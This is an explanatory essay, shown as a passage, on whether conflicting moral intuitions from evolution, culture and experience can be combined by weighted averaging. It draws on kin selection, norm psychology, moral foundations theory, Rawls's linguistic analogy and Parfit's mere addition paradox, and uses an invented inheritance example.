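# Can conflicting moral intuitions from evolution, culture and experience be combined by averaging?

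## What is a moral intuition, and what would it mean to combine several?

A moral intuition is a judgement that something is right, wrong, good or bad, which seems true to a person even though she has not inferred it from her other beliefs. Most people have many of them. For example, breaking a promise for a trivial gain seems wrong even before anyone gives a reason. Moral philosophers test their theories against intuitions, and other people often act on them. But intuitions conflict, both between people and within one person. Someone can feel that her own family has first claim on her help and feel just as firmly that a stranger's pain counts for as much as her brother's.

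Brian Tomasik discusses this conflict in *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013), an essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering. He traces moral views to genes, culture and life experience, which together determine which ideas a brain links with approval or disapproval, and how strongly. A person who had developed differently would therefore have held different views. He also lists smaller influences, such as tiredness, company and the film one watched the day before. He admits that many of his speculations are just-so stories until more evidence comes in. The practical question of how to handle conflicting intuitions still arises, because it requires only that upbringing makes some difference to moral views.

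Tomasik thinks that a person who sees that her moral views are partly an accident can choose how to respond. She may move towards other people's views, or she may keep her own and value agreement only because compromise is useful to her. Either way, she may end up somewhere between the views she started from, and she may want to calculate where. Aggregation is any rule that turns several judgements or values into one verdict or ranking, and a weight is the number that sets how much each of them counts. The most familiar such rule is the weighted average. Whether averaging makes sense here depends on what is being averaged.

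### Quick reactions and considered judgements

Psychologists mostly use "intuition" for something fast. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of liking or disliking, and without any awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion. Haidt's best-known illustration is a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story say at once that it was wrong, and only then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they bring up emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many end by saying that they can't explain why it was wrong but just know it was.

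Haidt counted both intuition and reasoning as cognition, rather than equating intuition with emotion and reasoning with thought. In reasoning, at least some of the steps are conscious, while in intuition only the result is. He presented his theory as a description of how people judge, not a claim that they judge well, and cited Baron's work on the bad and sometimes disastrous results of following moral intuitions in public policy.

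Many philosophers instead hold that an intuition is a "seeming", a state in which some claim presents itself as true. Bedke describes this now common view in *Intuitionism in Ethics*. A stick half under water looks bent even to somebody who knows that it is straight. In the same way, a moral claim can still seem true to a person who has stopped believing it, so the word "judgement" in the definition above has to be taken loosely. A seeming also need not be quick. The principle that whatever beats the second-best of three options must also beat the worst may take a moment to understand, but it still seems true without an argument. Bedke objects that the psychologists' usage, without finer distinctions, includes hunches and impulses in which no claim seems true at all.

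On this view, intuitions also give some support to the claims they present as true. Michael Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism holds that if a claim seems true to you and you believe it on that basis, your belief has some justification, though further evidence can defeat that justification.

A considered judgement is a stable, confident moral judgement made under good conditions. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, and *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) lists his conditions. The person wants to get the answer right, is calm and clear-headed, stands neither to gain nor to lose by the verdict, and either reaches it without hesitation or can hold it steady over time. Rawls thought the positions of judges and umpires encourage roughly this sort of judgement. His conditions rule out the ordinary excuses for a mistake, but a judgement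 that meets them can still be false. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would not exclude judgements that fail these conditions, because a hesitant or biased judgement may contain something worth keeping.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, critics of Rawls's method often use "intuition" and "considered judgement" interchangeably, although a person can reach a considered judgement by inference.

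*The evolution of moral intuitions and their feeling of rightness*, by Clavien and FitzGerald, gives an example of how a moral intuition can differ from a considered judgement. A Canadian eating out in Spain feels that she must leave a large tip, even though she knows that Spanish custom does not require one and judges that she has no obligation. A Spaniard in Canada may feel no urge to tip and still judge firmly that she ought to. This difference matters for averaging because the Canadian reached her judgement partly by discounting her first reaction. If she averages the two, she brings back some of what she had already decided to set aside.

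### Systematising, and whether there is anything to get right

Systematising one's intuitions means looking for a small set of general principles that fit and explain them and also settle new cases. Bedke repeats three well-known intuitions from Peter Singer that show why this is hard. It seems permissible to keep five dollars that would have saved a distant child's life, but impermissible to let a child drown in front of you to save five dollars on cleaning your shoes. It also seems that physical distance does not in itself matter morally. Somebody who finds all three compelling must either find another difference between the two children's situations or give up at least one of the intuitions.

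Philosophers call the end point of such revision reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches when she has adjusted her judgements about cases, her principles and her background beliefs until they fit together. Tomasik doubts that there is only one such state. Averaging instead produces a verdict while leaving the conflicting judgements unchanged, so the person does not have to decide which of her intuitions, if any, was mistaken.

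That last question leads into metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Some philosophers add that the facts must be independent of what anybody thinks. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* follows this stricter usage and defines an anti-realist as anyone who denies that moral facts exist independently of minds.

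Anti-realists deny it in several ways. Noncognitivists hold that moral claims are not attempts to report facts. Error theorists hold that moral judgements are such attempts but are systematically mistaken, because nothing in the world makes them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their view of moral talk to an atheist's view of talk about God. Other anti-realists accept that there are moral facts but hold that these facts depend on minds.

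The only part of this dispute that matters for combining intuitions is whether there is anything for an intuition to be right or wrong about. Realists think there is, while noncognitivists and error theorists, at least on the simple versions of their views, think there isn't. Views on which moral facts depend on minds may also allow for it. If "right for me" means "what I would endorse after full reflection", then my present intuitions can be better or worse guesses at what I would endorse.

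### An invented legacy

In an invented example, a woman must decide what to do with a legacy. She can give it all to her relatives, give it all to distant strangers in great need, or split it. Three intuitions bear on the choice: that she has a duty to her kin, that everyone deserves equal concern, and that one should respect local custom, which in her town favours the family. Each option gets an invented score from 1 to 10 under each intuition.

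| Option | Duty to kin (weight 0.4) | Equal concern for everyone (weight 0.4) | Local custom (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to relatives | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| All to distant strangers | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Split | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Write K, E and C for an option's scores on kin, equal concern and custom. The weighted average multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

Weighted average = (0.4 × K) + (0.4 × E) + (0.2 × C)

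The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

Weighted geometric mean = K^0.4 × E^0.4 × C^0.2

In both formulas the weights add up to 1.

The table assumes that the two columns share a common scale, so that a 10 for kin is the same amount of something as a 10 for equal concern. It also puts the bottom of every column at 1, but nobody has said what a score of 1 means or at what level a value gains nothing (its zero point). Most importantly, nobody has justified the weights. There is no single answer to what would make 0.4 the correct weight for duty to kin, because "averaging intuitions" can mean three different things.

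### Pooling, trading off and compromising

Suppose there is a fact about how good each option is, and the table's columns are fallible readings of it, like three thermometers in one room. In the top row, one reading is 10 and another is 1, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Averaging then pools unreliable estimates, and each weight measures how far to trust a source. The justification is that errors tend to cancel, but they do so only if each intuition carries some information about the fact and the intuitions are not all wrong in the same direction for the same reason.

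This reading is appealing because it treats intuition as similar to perception. Bedke quotes W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who shaped modern intuitionism, as calling the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics", on a par with the scientist's sense-perceptions. An error theorist would see no point in this kind of averaging, since she thinks there are no moral facts to estimate.

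The woman might reply that nothing in the top row needs correcting, because giving everything to her relatives really does fulfil her duty to them and fail everyone else. On this reading, kin and equal concern are two values she holds, both scores are accurate, and the average trades one value off against the other. A weight now measures how important a value is. Even if her intuitions about the scores are perfectly reliable, she still has to justify the claim that a gain on one value can make up for a loss on the other, and at a fixed rate of exchange.

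Ross listed seven basic duties, among them keeping promises, doing good and not doing harm, and held that each counts in its own right. If I have promised to help a friend move flat, my promise may outweigh the slightly greater good I could do elsewhere. Bedke points out that two people who argue about pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five may agree that the five lives count in favour and the one death counts against, and differ only over the weights. These examples resemble the table, but Ross denied that the weights are self-evident, and that the final verdict can be derived from the duties and their weights. He thought that reaching a verdict takes judgement. A person can therefore believe in several conflicting values and reject every formula for combining them.

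Tomasik, by contrast, depicts one person's moral view as a network that sums weighted considerations. But his network roughly describes how people reach their verdicts, and a brain that sums considerations might do it badly.

If people replace the columns, combining becomes a compromise between parties. The relatives, a charity that speaks for the strangers, and the neighbours each press the woman for a decision, and she looks for terms they can all accept. They don't have to think the outcome is correct, as long as each prefers it to what would happen without a deal, or each has had a fair hearing. In the first case a weight measures a party's bargaining power, and in the second its fair share of influence over the decision. Compromise doesn't require moral facts, which makes it attractive to anti-realists.

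Tomasik expects real compromises to weight views roughly by bargaining power, and thinks this is usually the best outcome one can hope for. He does not treat it as his own moral standard. The weak do badly out of it, and animals have a say only through humans who sympathise with them.

The parties may also be imaginary. A person can treat her own intuitions as delegates at a meeting, or imagine bargaining with the people she would have been had she grown up elsewhere. But imagined parties have no leverage, because they cannot walk out or retaliate. She has to set the weights on some other basis, such as fairness or her confidence in each view.

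Even when these three projects use the same table and formula, the same discovery can affect their weights differently. Suppose the woman learns that the local custom began as a way of avoiding a forgotten tax. If she is pooling estimates, she has learnt that one of her sources never tracked what she is trying to estimate, so its weight of 0.2 should fall, perhaps to zero. If she is trading off values, she may find that she still cares about honouring her town's ways, whatever their origin, and leave the weight alone. If she is compromising with her neighbours, they are still as numerous and insistent as before. If a thousand newcomers then moved in and copied the custom without thinking, their agreement would add almost no evidence and need not change what she values, but it could make the neighbours much harder to refuse in a compromise.

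## How do evolution, culture and experience produce moral intuitions?

The woman with the legacy had no agreed way to set her weights. She might instead weight the sources of her intuitions, with one number each for evolution, culture and her own experience. This works only if she can tell which source produced which intuition. Of her three columns, duty to kin looks like a product of natural selection, respect for local custom is plainly cultural, and equal concern for strangers may come from what she has seen of the world. To check these matches, she needs to know how each source works.

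### Evolution

Natural selection can favour helping relatives even at a cost to the helper, because relatives often carry copies of the same genes. The degree of relatedness, r, is the chance that two individuals share a given gene through common ancestors, over and above the average for the population. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a tendency to help kin will spread:

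r × b > c

Here b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. Suppose helping gives the relative three extra offspring and leaves the helper with one fewer. For a sibling, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours helping. For a cousin, 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, which is less than 1, so it doesn't. The benefit to a cousin would have to be more than eight times the cost.

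Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, explain the rule by imagining a population with three inherited dispositions. Some individuals never help kin at a cost to themselves. Others help whenever the relative gains more than they lose. A third group helps only when the relative's gain, multiplied by r, is more than they lose. For siblings, r is one half. If a sibling would gain 3 and the helper would lose 1, those who never help keep the equivalent of one copy of their genes in the next generation but forgo 1.5. If the sibling would gain only 1.5, those who help whenever the gain exceeds the loss give up one copy for 0.75. Only the third group does well in both cases, so over many generations its disposition should replace the others.

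Hamilton's rule describes which dispositions spread, not what people are thinking. A mother loves her children without aiming to spread her genes. She has this disposition because ancestral mothers who had it left more surviving offspring, who inherited it. An evolved disposition may also no longer be useful. The taste for sugar helped people survive when sugar was scarce, but now it contributes to illness.

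Kin selection cannot explain help between friends, so biologists appeal to reciprocal altruism, in which helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the favour is returned later. Someone who takes favours and returns none does even better, so the exchange lasts only if people notice cheats and stop helping them. This would explain why a friend who never returns a favour seems to have wronged you, while a brother can keep receiving help without owing any in return.

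Cosmides and colleagues argue that separate problems of social life produced separate mental mechanisms, each with its own cues and feelings, rather than one general moral faculty. For example, sharing a catch widely protects everyone against a bad week when success in hunting depends mostly on luck, but it rewards the idle when success depends on effort. A group project collapses unless members punish free riders, but two partners can leave each other. Killing a rival from another group has often brought a man praise, while killing a member of his own band has brought shame.

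This argument is plausible but indirect. A good general learner could also pick up one rule for bad luck and another for idleness, so different intuitions do not by themselves prove that people inherit different mechanisms. Cosmides and colleagues' best evidence comes from research on siblings by Debra Lieberman with Tooby and Cosmides. Nobody can see another person's genes, so people who treat kin differently must rely on cues to identify them. An older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, while a younger child, who has no such evidence about an older brother, can register how many years they live together.

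Among people whose only cue was how long they had lived with a sibling, the number of years predicted both how much they helped that sibling and how disgusted they were by the thought of sex with them. Among people who had seen their mother with the baby, helping and disgust were both high regardless of how long they had lived together. Researchers have since replicated the pattern for helping six times, in samples from the United States, Argentina, Belgium and a traditional Carib society. The cues also predicted how wrong people thought it was for other siblings to have sex. Years spent with a sibling of the same sex made no difference to that judgement, which is evidence against the explanation that people from traditional families are just stricter.

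In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) propose that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, a theory they call morality as cooperation. They use game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They predict that people in every culture will regard all seven as good.

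To test this, they searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies, a stratified random sample from six regions of the world, and collected 3,460 paragraphs. In these they found 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a display of dominance.

The result is a little weaker than 961 out of 962 sounds. On average, there was evidence on only 4.4 of the seven behaviours for each society, and coders could count a bare mention of "property rights" as approval. Two authors coded the paragraphs first. An independent coder who did not know the hypothesis then agreed with them only moderately overall, and poorly on dividing resources, until the three discussed their differences. But they disagreed only about whether a paragraph contained a judgement, never about whether the judgement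 was favourable. A bigger problem is that, under the theory, people can condemn cooperation when it damages some larger cooperation, as when thieves work loyally together, which makes counterexamples easier to explain away.

### Culture

People also absorb the rules of the society they grow up in. *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) defines a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do that holds whether or not any law or institution backs it. Every known society has norms, but their content varies widely. The Semai of the Malaysian rainforest forbid hitting and even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America prize displays of bravado in fighting. Almost all societies prohibit sex within the nuclear family, but in Roman Egypt brothers and sisters married openly. Some societies treat marriage to anyone in one's own tribe as incest.

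Sripada and Stich explain this mixture with a model of how people learn norms, summarised in *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality* (Stich, 2008). An acquisition mechanism identifies the rules that people are usually punished for breaking, infers what they require and stores them. An execution mechanism then checks behaviour against the stored rules and motivates people to comply and to punish those who don't. The motivation is intrinsic, meaning people want to follow a rule for its own sake and not just to avoid punishment. Because children acquire whatever norms surround them, a rule about burying the dead can feel as binding as a rule about violence.

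Children learn these rules early. Sripada and Stich cite work by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who used economic games to compare norms of fairness and cooperation in 15 small-scale societies. Much of the variation between adults was already present among nine-year-olds. When Richard Shweder and colleagues compared moral norms in Hyde Park, Illinois, with those in Bhubaneswar, India, they found most of the differences in place by age seven.

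An experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter shows that people will pay to enforce a norm. They put 240 participants into groups of four and gave each person 20 units of money. Each unit invested in a common project paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. If all four invested everything, each ended with 32 units, but someone who kept everything while the other three invested everything ended with 44. After each round, participants could pay one unit to take three from somebody else. Participants were anonymous and the groups changed every round, so a punisher could gain neither money nor reputation. Even so, 84.3 per cent of participants punished someone at least once in six rounds, and 34.3 per cent did so five times or more. This is good evidence that people have a motive to punish, but it cannot show whether they inherit that motive or learn it.

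Culture can also affect judgements that seem too basic to vary, such as the judgement that deliberate harm is worse than an accident with the same result. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues gave people in ten societies stories in which the harm was the same but the intention differed. According to the internet forum post *Moral intuitions are surprisingly variable*, people in Los Angeles judged the deliberate harm much more severely, people in a Fijian community judged by the outcome alone, and in one other society the difference was not statistically significant.

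In Sripada and Stich's model, a child could absorb many kinds of norm, but Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, think some are far easier to learn than others. People learn to fear snakes quickly but hardly ever learn to fear flowers, and Haidt and Joseph suggest that evolution has prepared moral learning in the same way. They searched five works on human values and on chimpanzees for situations that regularly provoke approval or disapproval. Suffering, hierarchy and reciprocity appeared in all five, and they added purity because of research on disgust. They propose that each of these four has its own module, a fast, automatic mental process that responds to a certain pattern with a flash of approval or disapproval. This proposal became moral foundations theory, whose later version lists care, fairness, loyalty to the ingroup, authority and purity.

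A module evolved to handle certain situations, called its proper domain. Its actual domain is everything that sets it off now, which may include many other things. Compassion evolved as a response to the distress of one's own child, but other people's children, starving adults on television and baby seals now set it off too. Cultures build different moralities partly by changing what sets a module off. Racists, for instance, direct disgust or anger at a group by teaching others to see its members as dirty or as cheats.

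Cultures also differ in how much they use each module. Haidt and Joseph found that American liberals relied mainly on virtues related to suffering and reciprocity, while conservatives also drew on authority and purity. The same virtue can rest on different modules. For example, loyalty to a friend draws on reciprocity, while loyalty to a general draws on hierarchy. A culture can also combine several virtues into one ideal. Under the old Arab ideal of *hamasa*, a person had to fight bravely, bear bad luck patiently and never give up on revenge, but also had to protect weaker people and stand up to powerful ones.

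Curry and colleagues object that moral foundations theory has no separate place for helping kin, returning favours, bravery or property. They also say that its list is ad hoc, whereas theirs follows from game theory. Stich doubts that cooperation was central to the evolution of morality, since rules about food, sex and the dead are just as widespread as rules about returning favours. Anyone who wanted to give each foundation an equal weight would have to settle this dispute first, because duty to kin would get a seventh of the total on Curry's list but has no separate entry on the list of foundations.

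### Is any of it innate?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks all of these researchers are too quick to conclude that morality is innate. *Is Morality Innate?* counts a trait as innate if people acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to that trait. Pigeons can learn to play a toy piano without an inborn faculty for it. Prinz argues that morality is likewise a by-product of emotions and learning abilities that evolved for other purposes. To prove him wrong, someone would have to find universal moral rules, exclude other explanations for them, and show that the inherited mechanisms behind them are specifically moral.

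He doubts that a universal rule against harm exists. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy became a man by beheading an innocent person from the next village. The claim that every society forbids harm unless there is an overriding reason for it is empty if almost anything can count as an overriding reason. Societies also need limits on violence to last, so they may have invented similar rules for that reason, much as people nearly everywhere have invented clothing. This explanation would also fit the findings of Curry and colleagues, who do not deny it, since they count cultural solutions as part of morality.

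Sharing also varies between cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Western players offer about 45 per cent on average, while the Machiguenga of Peru offered 26 per cent on average and most often only 15. Prinz connects these low offers to the Machiguenga's life on small family farms, where they rarely depend on people who are not relatives.

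Prinz concedes that people may have inherited a tendency to avoid incest. But he argues that people who already find something disgusting do not need a moral rule against it, and that disgust need not involve guilt, since people do not feel guilty about having eaten mouldy bread. He cites a survey by Nancy Thornhill in which only 44 per cent of cultures had a taboo on incest within the immediate family, whereas Sripada and Stich call such prohibitions nearly universal. Prinz makes a similar argument about Haidt and Joseph's four modules. Disgust, sympathy and anger may be innate, but a society turns them into moral feelings when it teaches people to blame others for an act and to feel guilt or shame if they commit it themselves.

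Both sides accept that people inherit emotional dispositions and that cultures shape them. They still disagree about whether what people inherit is already moral.

Lieberman and Thalma Lobel questioned adults who had grown up in communal children's houses on Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children of about the same age ate, slept and bathed together. The longer these people had lived with peers of the opposite sex, the more disgusting they found the idea of sex with them, and the more wrong they thought it was for kibbutz classmates to have sex. When Lieberman and Lobel controlled statistically for disgust, the link between years together and moral judgement disappeared. This fits Prinz's view, because a feeling that need not be moral seems to come first and the moral judgement to follow from it. The findings fit poorly with the view that the judgement comes from teaching alone, because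 these people had similar upbringings and the strength of their judgements still varied with the years they had spent together.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2022) challenges the view that people inherit a specialised psychology for norms, and proposes that general learning plays a larger role.

Someone trying to combine her intuitions, however, can leave much of this unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes the capacity to make moral judgements from their content. Even if the capacity is a by-product, inherited emotions may still shape what people judge to be right. People may also reach some judgements by reasoning, as they do in physics, even if the capacity evolved because it was useful. The woman's three intuitions differ in content, so proof that people inherit a moral faculty would not help her weight them.

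### Experience

Two people from the same culture, even from the same family, can have different intuitions because they have had different experiences. Haidt and Joseph stress learning from examples. A child meets many acts of kindness and cruelty, in daily life and in stories, sees how more experienced people respond, and gradually learns which features of a situation matter. They compare this to how a neural network adjusts its responses bit by bit over many cases, and they don't think memorising a principle can replace this kind of learning.

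A related account explains moral intuitions through reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward and punishment. An action that has often led to bad results comes to feel bad in itself, even when it would do good. The psychologist Fiery Cushman has used this idea to explain why people who would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley often refuse to push a man in front of it. In his account, pushing someone feels worse because pushing people has often led to injuries and scoldings, while flipping switches has not.

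In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to sacrifice one person to save five. Both groups were more willing to do it by flipping a switch than by pushing someone off a bridge. Cushman's account predicts this agreement, since pushing people tends to hurt them in both countries, but so does the theory that people inherit an aversion to hands-on violence. A pattern found across cultures could therefore be inherited or learned from experiences that nearly everyone has.

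The philosopher Shaun Nichols applies a similar idea to rules. Children hear a lot about people who did something forbidden, and very little about people who failed to stop others from doing it. From such examples, a child can reasonably infer a rule against doing the act, but not a rule that everyone must minimize the number of such acts. On this view, a child could acquire the intuition that one may not kill one person to prevent five killings, even if she neither inherited it nor was explicitly taught it.

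Another philosopher, Peter Railton, argues that learned feelings can contain information that a person cannot put into words. People who condemn Julie and Mark, the siblings in Haidt's story, may be responding to the risk they took. The story's happy ending does not show that the risk was worth taking. If Railton is right, people may have a reason for an intuition even when they cannot state it.

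Experience continues to change intuitions in adulthood. *Multicultural Interactions Decrease the Tendency to View Any Act as Unambiguously Wrong* cites earlier findings that people with more exposure to other cultures judge wrongdoing more leniently and make more utilitarian choices, which aim at the greatest total benefit. This association could also arise because flexible people seek out people from other cultures. Some influences are much briefer. Cosmides and colleagues mention a finding that low blood sugar increases support for redistributing wealth. Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement are partly meant to exclude such effects.

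### One intuition, several sources

Partiality to family and friends seems to be the clearest case of conflict between evolution and culture, although in some places culture reinforces that partiality. Suppose a friend has injured someone through reckless driving, and you could protect him by lying under oath. Reciprocity gives you a motive to stand by him, but the court asks you to treat him like anybody else. *Moral intuitions are surprisingly variable* reports research by Charles Hampden-Turner and Fons Trompenaars in which people in English-speaking countries were among the most inclined to keep to the impartial rule, and people in Russia and China were much less so.

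Besides the Chuuk case, Curry and colleagues noted 18 conflicts between pairs of their seven values in their ethnographic records. In nine of them, helping one's family conflicted with helping one's group. According to their theory, both values have evolutionary roots, so two conflicting intuitions can both come from evolution.

The kibbutz findings are even harder to divide among evolution, culture and experience. If Lieberman and her colleagues are right, the adults' discomfort depended on an inherited mechanism that treats a shared childhood as a sign of kinship, a culture that raised unrelated children together, and the years each of them had spent in the children's house. If any one of these had been missing, the discomfort would probably not have developed. We therefore can't say what percentage of it came from evolution, just as we can't say what percentage of a rectangle's area comes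 from its width.

Twin studies estimate how much of the variation in an attitude within a particular population goes with genetic differences. They compare identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The resulting figure, the heritability, does not measure how much of one person's intuition her genes produced, so it cannot supply the missing percentages. If everyone in the children's house had inherited the same kin-detecting mechanism, it would explain none of the differences between them, and the heritability of their discomfort could be zero, even though none of them would have felt it without the mechanism.

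Comparisons between countries don't isolate culture either. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* compared how 273 Americans and 301 Chinese rated 24 moral violations, each set in four kinds of relationship. The Americans were 44 years old on average and the Chinese 28. Without a correction for age, a difference between the two groups could reflect nationality or the Americans' extra 16 years, on average, of dealing with friends and relatives.

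The woman with the legacy has the same problem with her columns. Her sense of duty to her relatives may come partly from kin selection, but she also grew up with some of them, in a town whose custom favours the family. That custom may not be purely cultural either, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an inherited tendency to favour kin may have helped to shape "family first" norms. If so, her columns for kin and custom partly count the same influence.

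The repetition affects her decision. With the original weights, giving everything to her relatives scores 5.6 on the weighted average, and giving everything to distant strangers scores 4.8. If she drops custom because it repeats kin and gives the two remaining columns 0.5 each, both options score 5.5. Her relatives' lead came entirely from counting custom as a separate source.

She also cannot attribute equal concern to experience alone. It may have come from travel or reading, from a religion or legal system that teaches impartiality, or from reasoning, which was not on her list of sources. On Haidt and Joseph's account, it may also draw on the compassion that evolved for one's own children and now responds to strangers. In that case, evolution contributed to both her concern for strangers and her loyalty to kin, so she could not decide which should count for more by giving evolution a single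 weight.

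## Can one consistent theory keep all our intuitions?

The woman with the legacy could not set her weights by tracing each intuition to its source. But her intuitions might already follow principles she has never put into words. If she could find them, she would know how duty to kin and equal concern fit together, and she would not have to invent weights. John Rawls suggested something like this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he compared moral philosophy to the study of grammar.

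### Moral theory as grammar

Native speakers can tell whether a sentence is well formed even if they have never heard it. A linguist looks for principles that sort sentences as native speakers do. Rawls thought that moral philosophy begins with a similar search for principles that, together with our beliefs about the facts, would lead us to the moral judgements we actually make. He expected these principles to go well beyond everyday maxims, just as the grammar of English goes well beyond what most English speakers can explain.

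In *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2006) turned the comparison into a psychological theory. They distinguish knowledge that people can state from knowledge that shows only in what they do. A baseball player runs to the right spot to catch a ball without working out the equation for its path. English speakers say "Frank's foolish" but never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's" to mean "than Joe is", though few could explain the rule and nobody teaches it to children. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that children are born with some principles of grammar, including a limited set of options that the language around them settles. Hauser and colleagues propose that people are likewise born with moral principles, with options that each culture settles. For example, every culture generally forbids killing, but cultures allow different exceptions, and some have expected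 a husband or relatives to kill an adulterous wife.

The legal scholar John Mikhail worked out a small piece of such a grammar in *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007), which treats people as intuitive lawyers who unconsciously apply two legal rules to trolley cases. One rule forbids deliberate harmful contact with another person. The other, the principle of double effect, can excuse a harm that is only a side effect of a greater good. It can excuse someone who flips the switch, because she foresees a death but doesn't need it to save the five, but not someone who pushes a man in front of the trolley, because she uses the contact to stop it.

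Mikhail has two main arguments for a moral grammar. The first is that people can judge endless new cases, so they must be applying rules rather than remembering verdicts. The second is that children's judgements seem to go beyond what their upbringing could have taught them. This second argument is weaker if Shaun Nichols is right that a child can infer a rule against doing an act from ordinary examples of wrongdoing. Mikhail claims only "at least modest support" for an innate moral faculty.

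### An elegant machine or a kludge

Stich (2006), in *Is Morality an Elegant Machine or a Kludge?*, suspects that human morality resembles a kludge, a clumsy machine assembled from whatever parts were available, more than it resembles a grammar. He splits the opposing view, which he calls the elegant machine, into three claims and disputes each of them.

Defenders of the idea that people have a moral competence claim that moral judgements come from a single set of rules that work smoothly together. Stich points to Nichols's research on agency and responsibility, in which people's intuitions seem inconsistent. Nichols attributes these intuitions to several mechanisms, including one for inferring what other people think and feel, a group of emotional responses, and some unemotional beliefs, perhaps including the belief that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Stich thinks that if Nichols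 is roughly right, it may be most natural to say that people have no moral competence at all.

Hauser and colleagues could answer that competence differs from performance, as when a tired speaker makes mistakes even though she knows the grammar of her language. In the stronger version of their theory, we judge an act by unconsciously analysing who did what, and with what intention, before emotion or reasoning begins. Inconsistent answers might therefore come from outside the moral faculty. This reply can save the theory, but defenders could also use it to dismiss any awkward intuition unless they say beforehand what counts as a mistake. They do make one testable prediction, that people whose emotional circuits had stopped working should still make normal moral judgements, even if they behaved badly.

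The elegant machine's defenders also claim that the important features of these rules are innate, so deep moral disagreements come from different settings of the same switches. Culture only selects each setting from a few options that were there from the start. Stich thinks culture supplies much of the content. He cites Nichols's study of 500 years of etiquette, in which many kinds of rule came and went, but rules against disgusting behaviour tended to survive because people noticed and remembered them. Nichols explains the survival of rules against causing pain similarly. Hauser and colleagues would attribute the variation to different settings, but they admit nobody yet knows whether a child's surroundings contain enough information for the child to build a morality without innate principles.

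Finally, the elegant machine's defenders say that innate moral principles exist because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. On Stich's view, moral rules can spread much as infections do, without benefiting the people who carry them. Disgust was presumably there long before table manners, and distress at suffering probably came before morality, so rules that arouse either feeling draw on a reaction that evolved for something else. Hauser and colleagues leave open how the moral faculty evolved, and propose to study whether other animals share parts of it, such as the ability to tell an accident from a deliberate act.

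Stich calls his preference for the kludge a hunch and accepts that the truth may lie somewhere in between. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, researchers have since moved towards hybrid accounts, in which culture greatly modifies a shared biological core.

Neither picture shows whether a consistent theory could keep all our intuitions. Mechanisms with separate origins might happen to agree, and a single set of rules might produce conflicting verdicts. Ethics also differs from grammar in that if all native speakers accept a sentence, they can hardly be wrong that it is grammatical, but a whole society can approve of slavery and, most of us think, be wrong. Hauser and colleagues mention another difference. Linguists who discover a principle of grammar go on talking as before, whereas someone who discovers a principle behind her moral judgements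 may start to apply it deliberately. She may also decide that it is a bad principle. So even a perfect grammar of her moral sense would only describe how she tends to judge, including any contradictions.

### The mere addition paradox

The philosopher Derek Parfit found such a contradiction in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In the version below, a person's welfare is how well her whole life goes for her, and any life with welfare above zero is worth living.

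| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 people at 10 and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 people at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

Many people find all three of these judgements attractive:

- **A+ is not worse than A.** The original hundred are as well off as before, and the extra hundred have lives worth living. We can suppose that the two groups never meet, so nobody suffers from the inequality.
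- **B is better than A+.** Half the people lose 2 each and the other half gain 4 each. The total and the average both rise, and the inequality disappears.
- **B is worse than A.** Everybody in A has a better life than anybody in B, and it doesn't seem that extra people can make up for that.

"Better than" also seems to be transitive, which means that if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. If B is worse than A, then, since B is better than A+, A must be better than A+. This contradicts our earlier claim that A+ is not worse than A.

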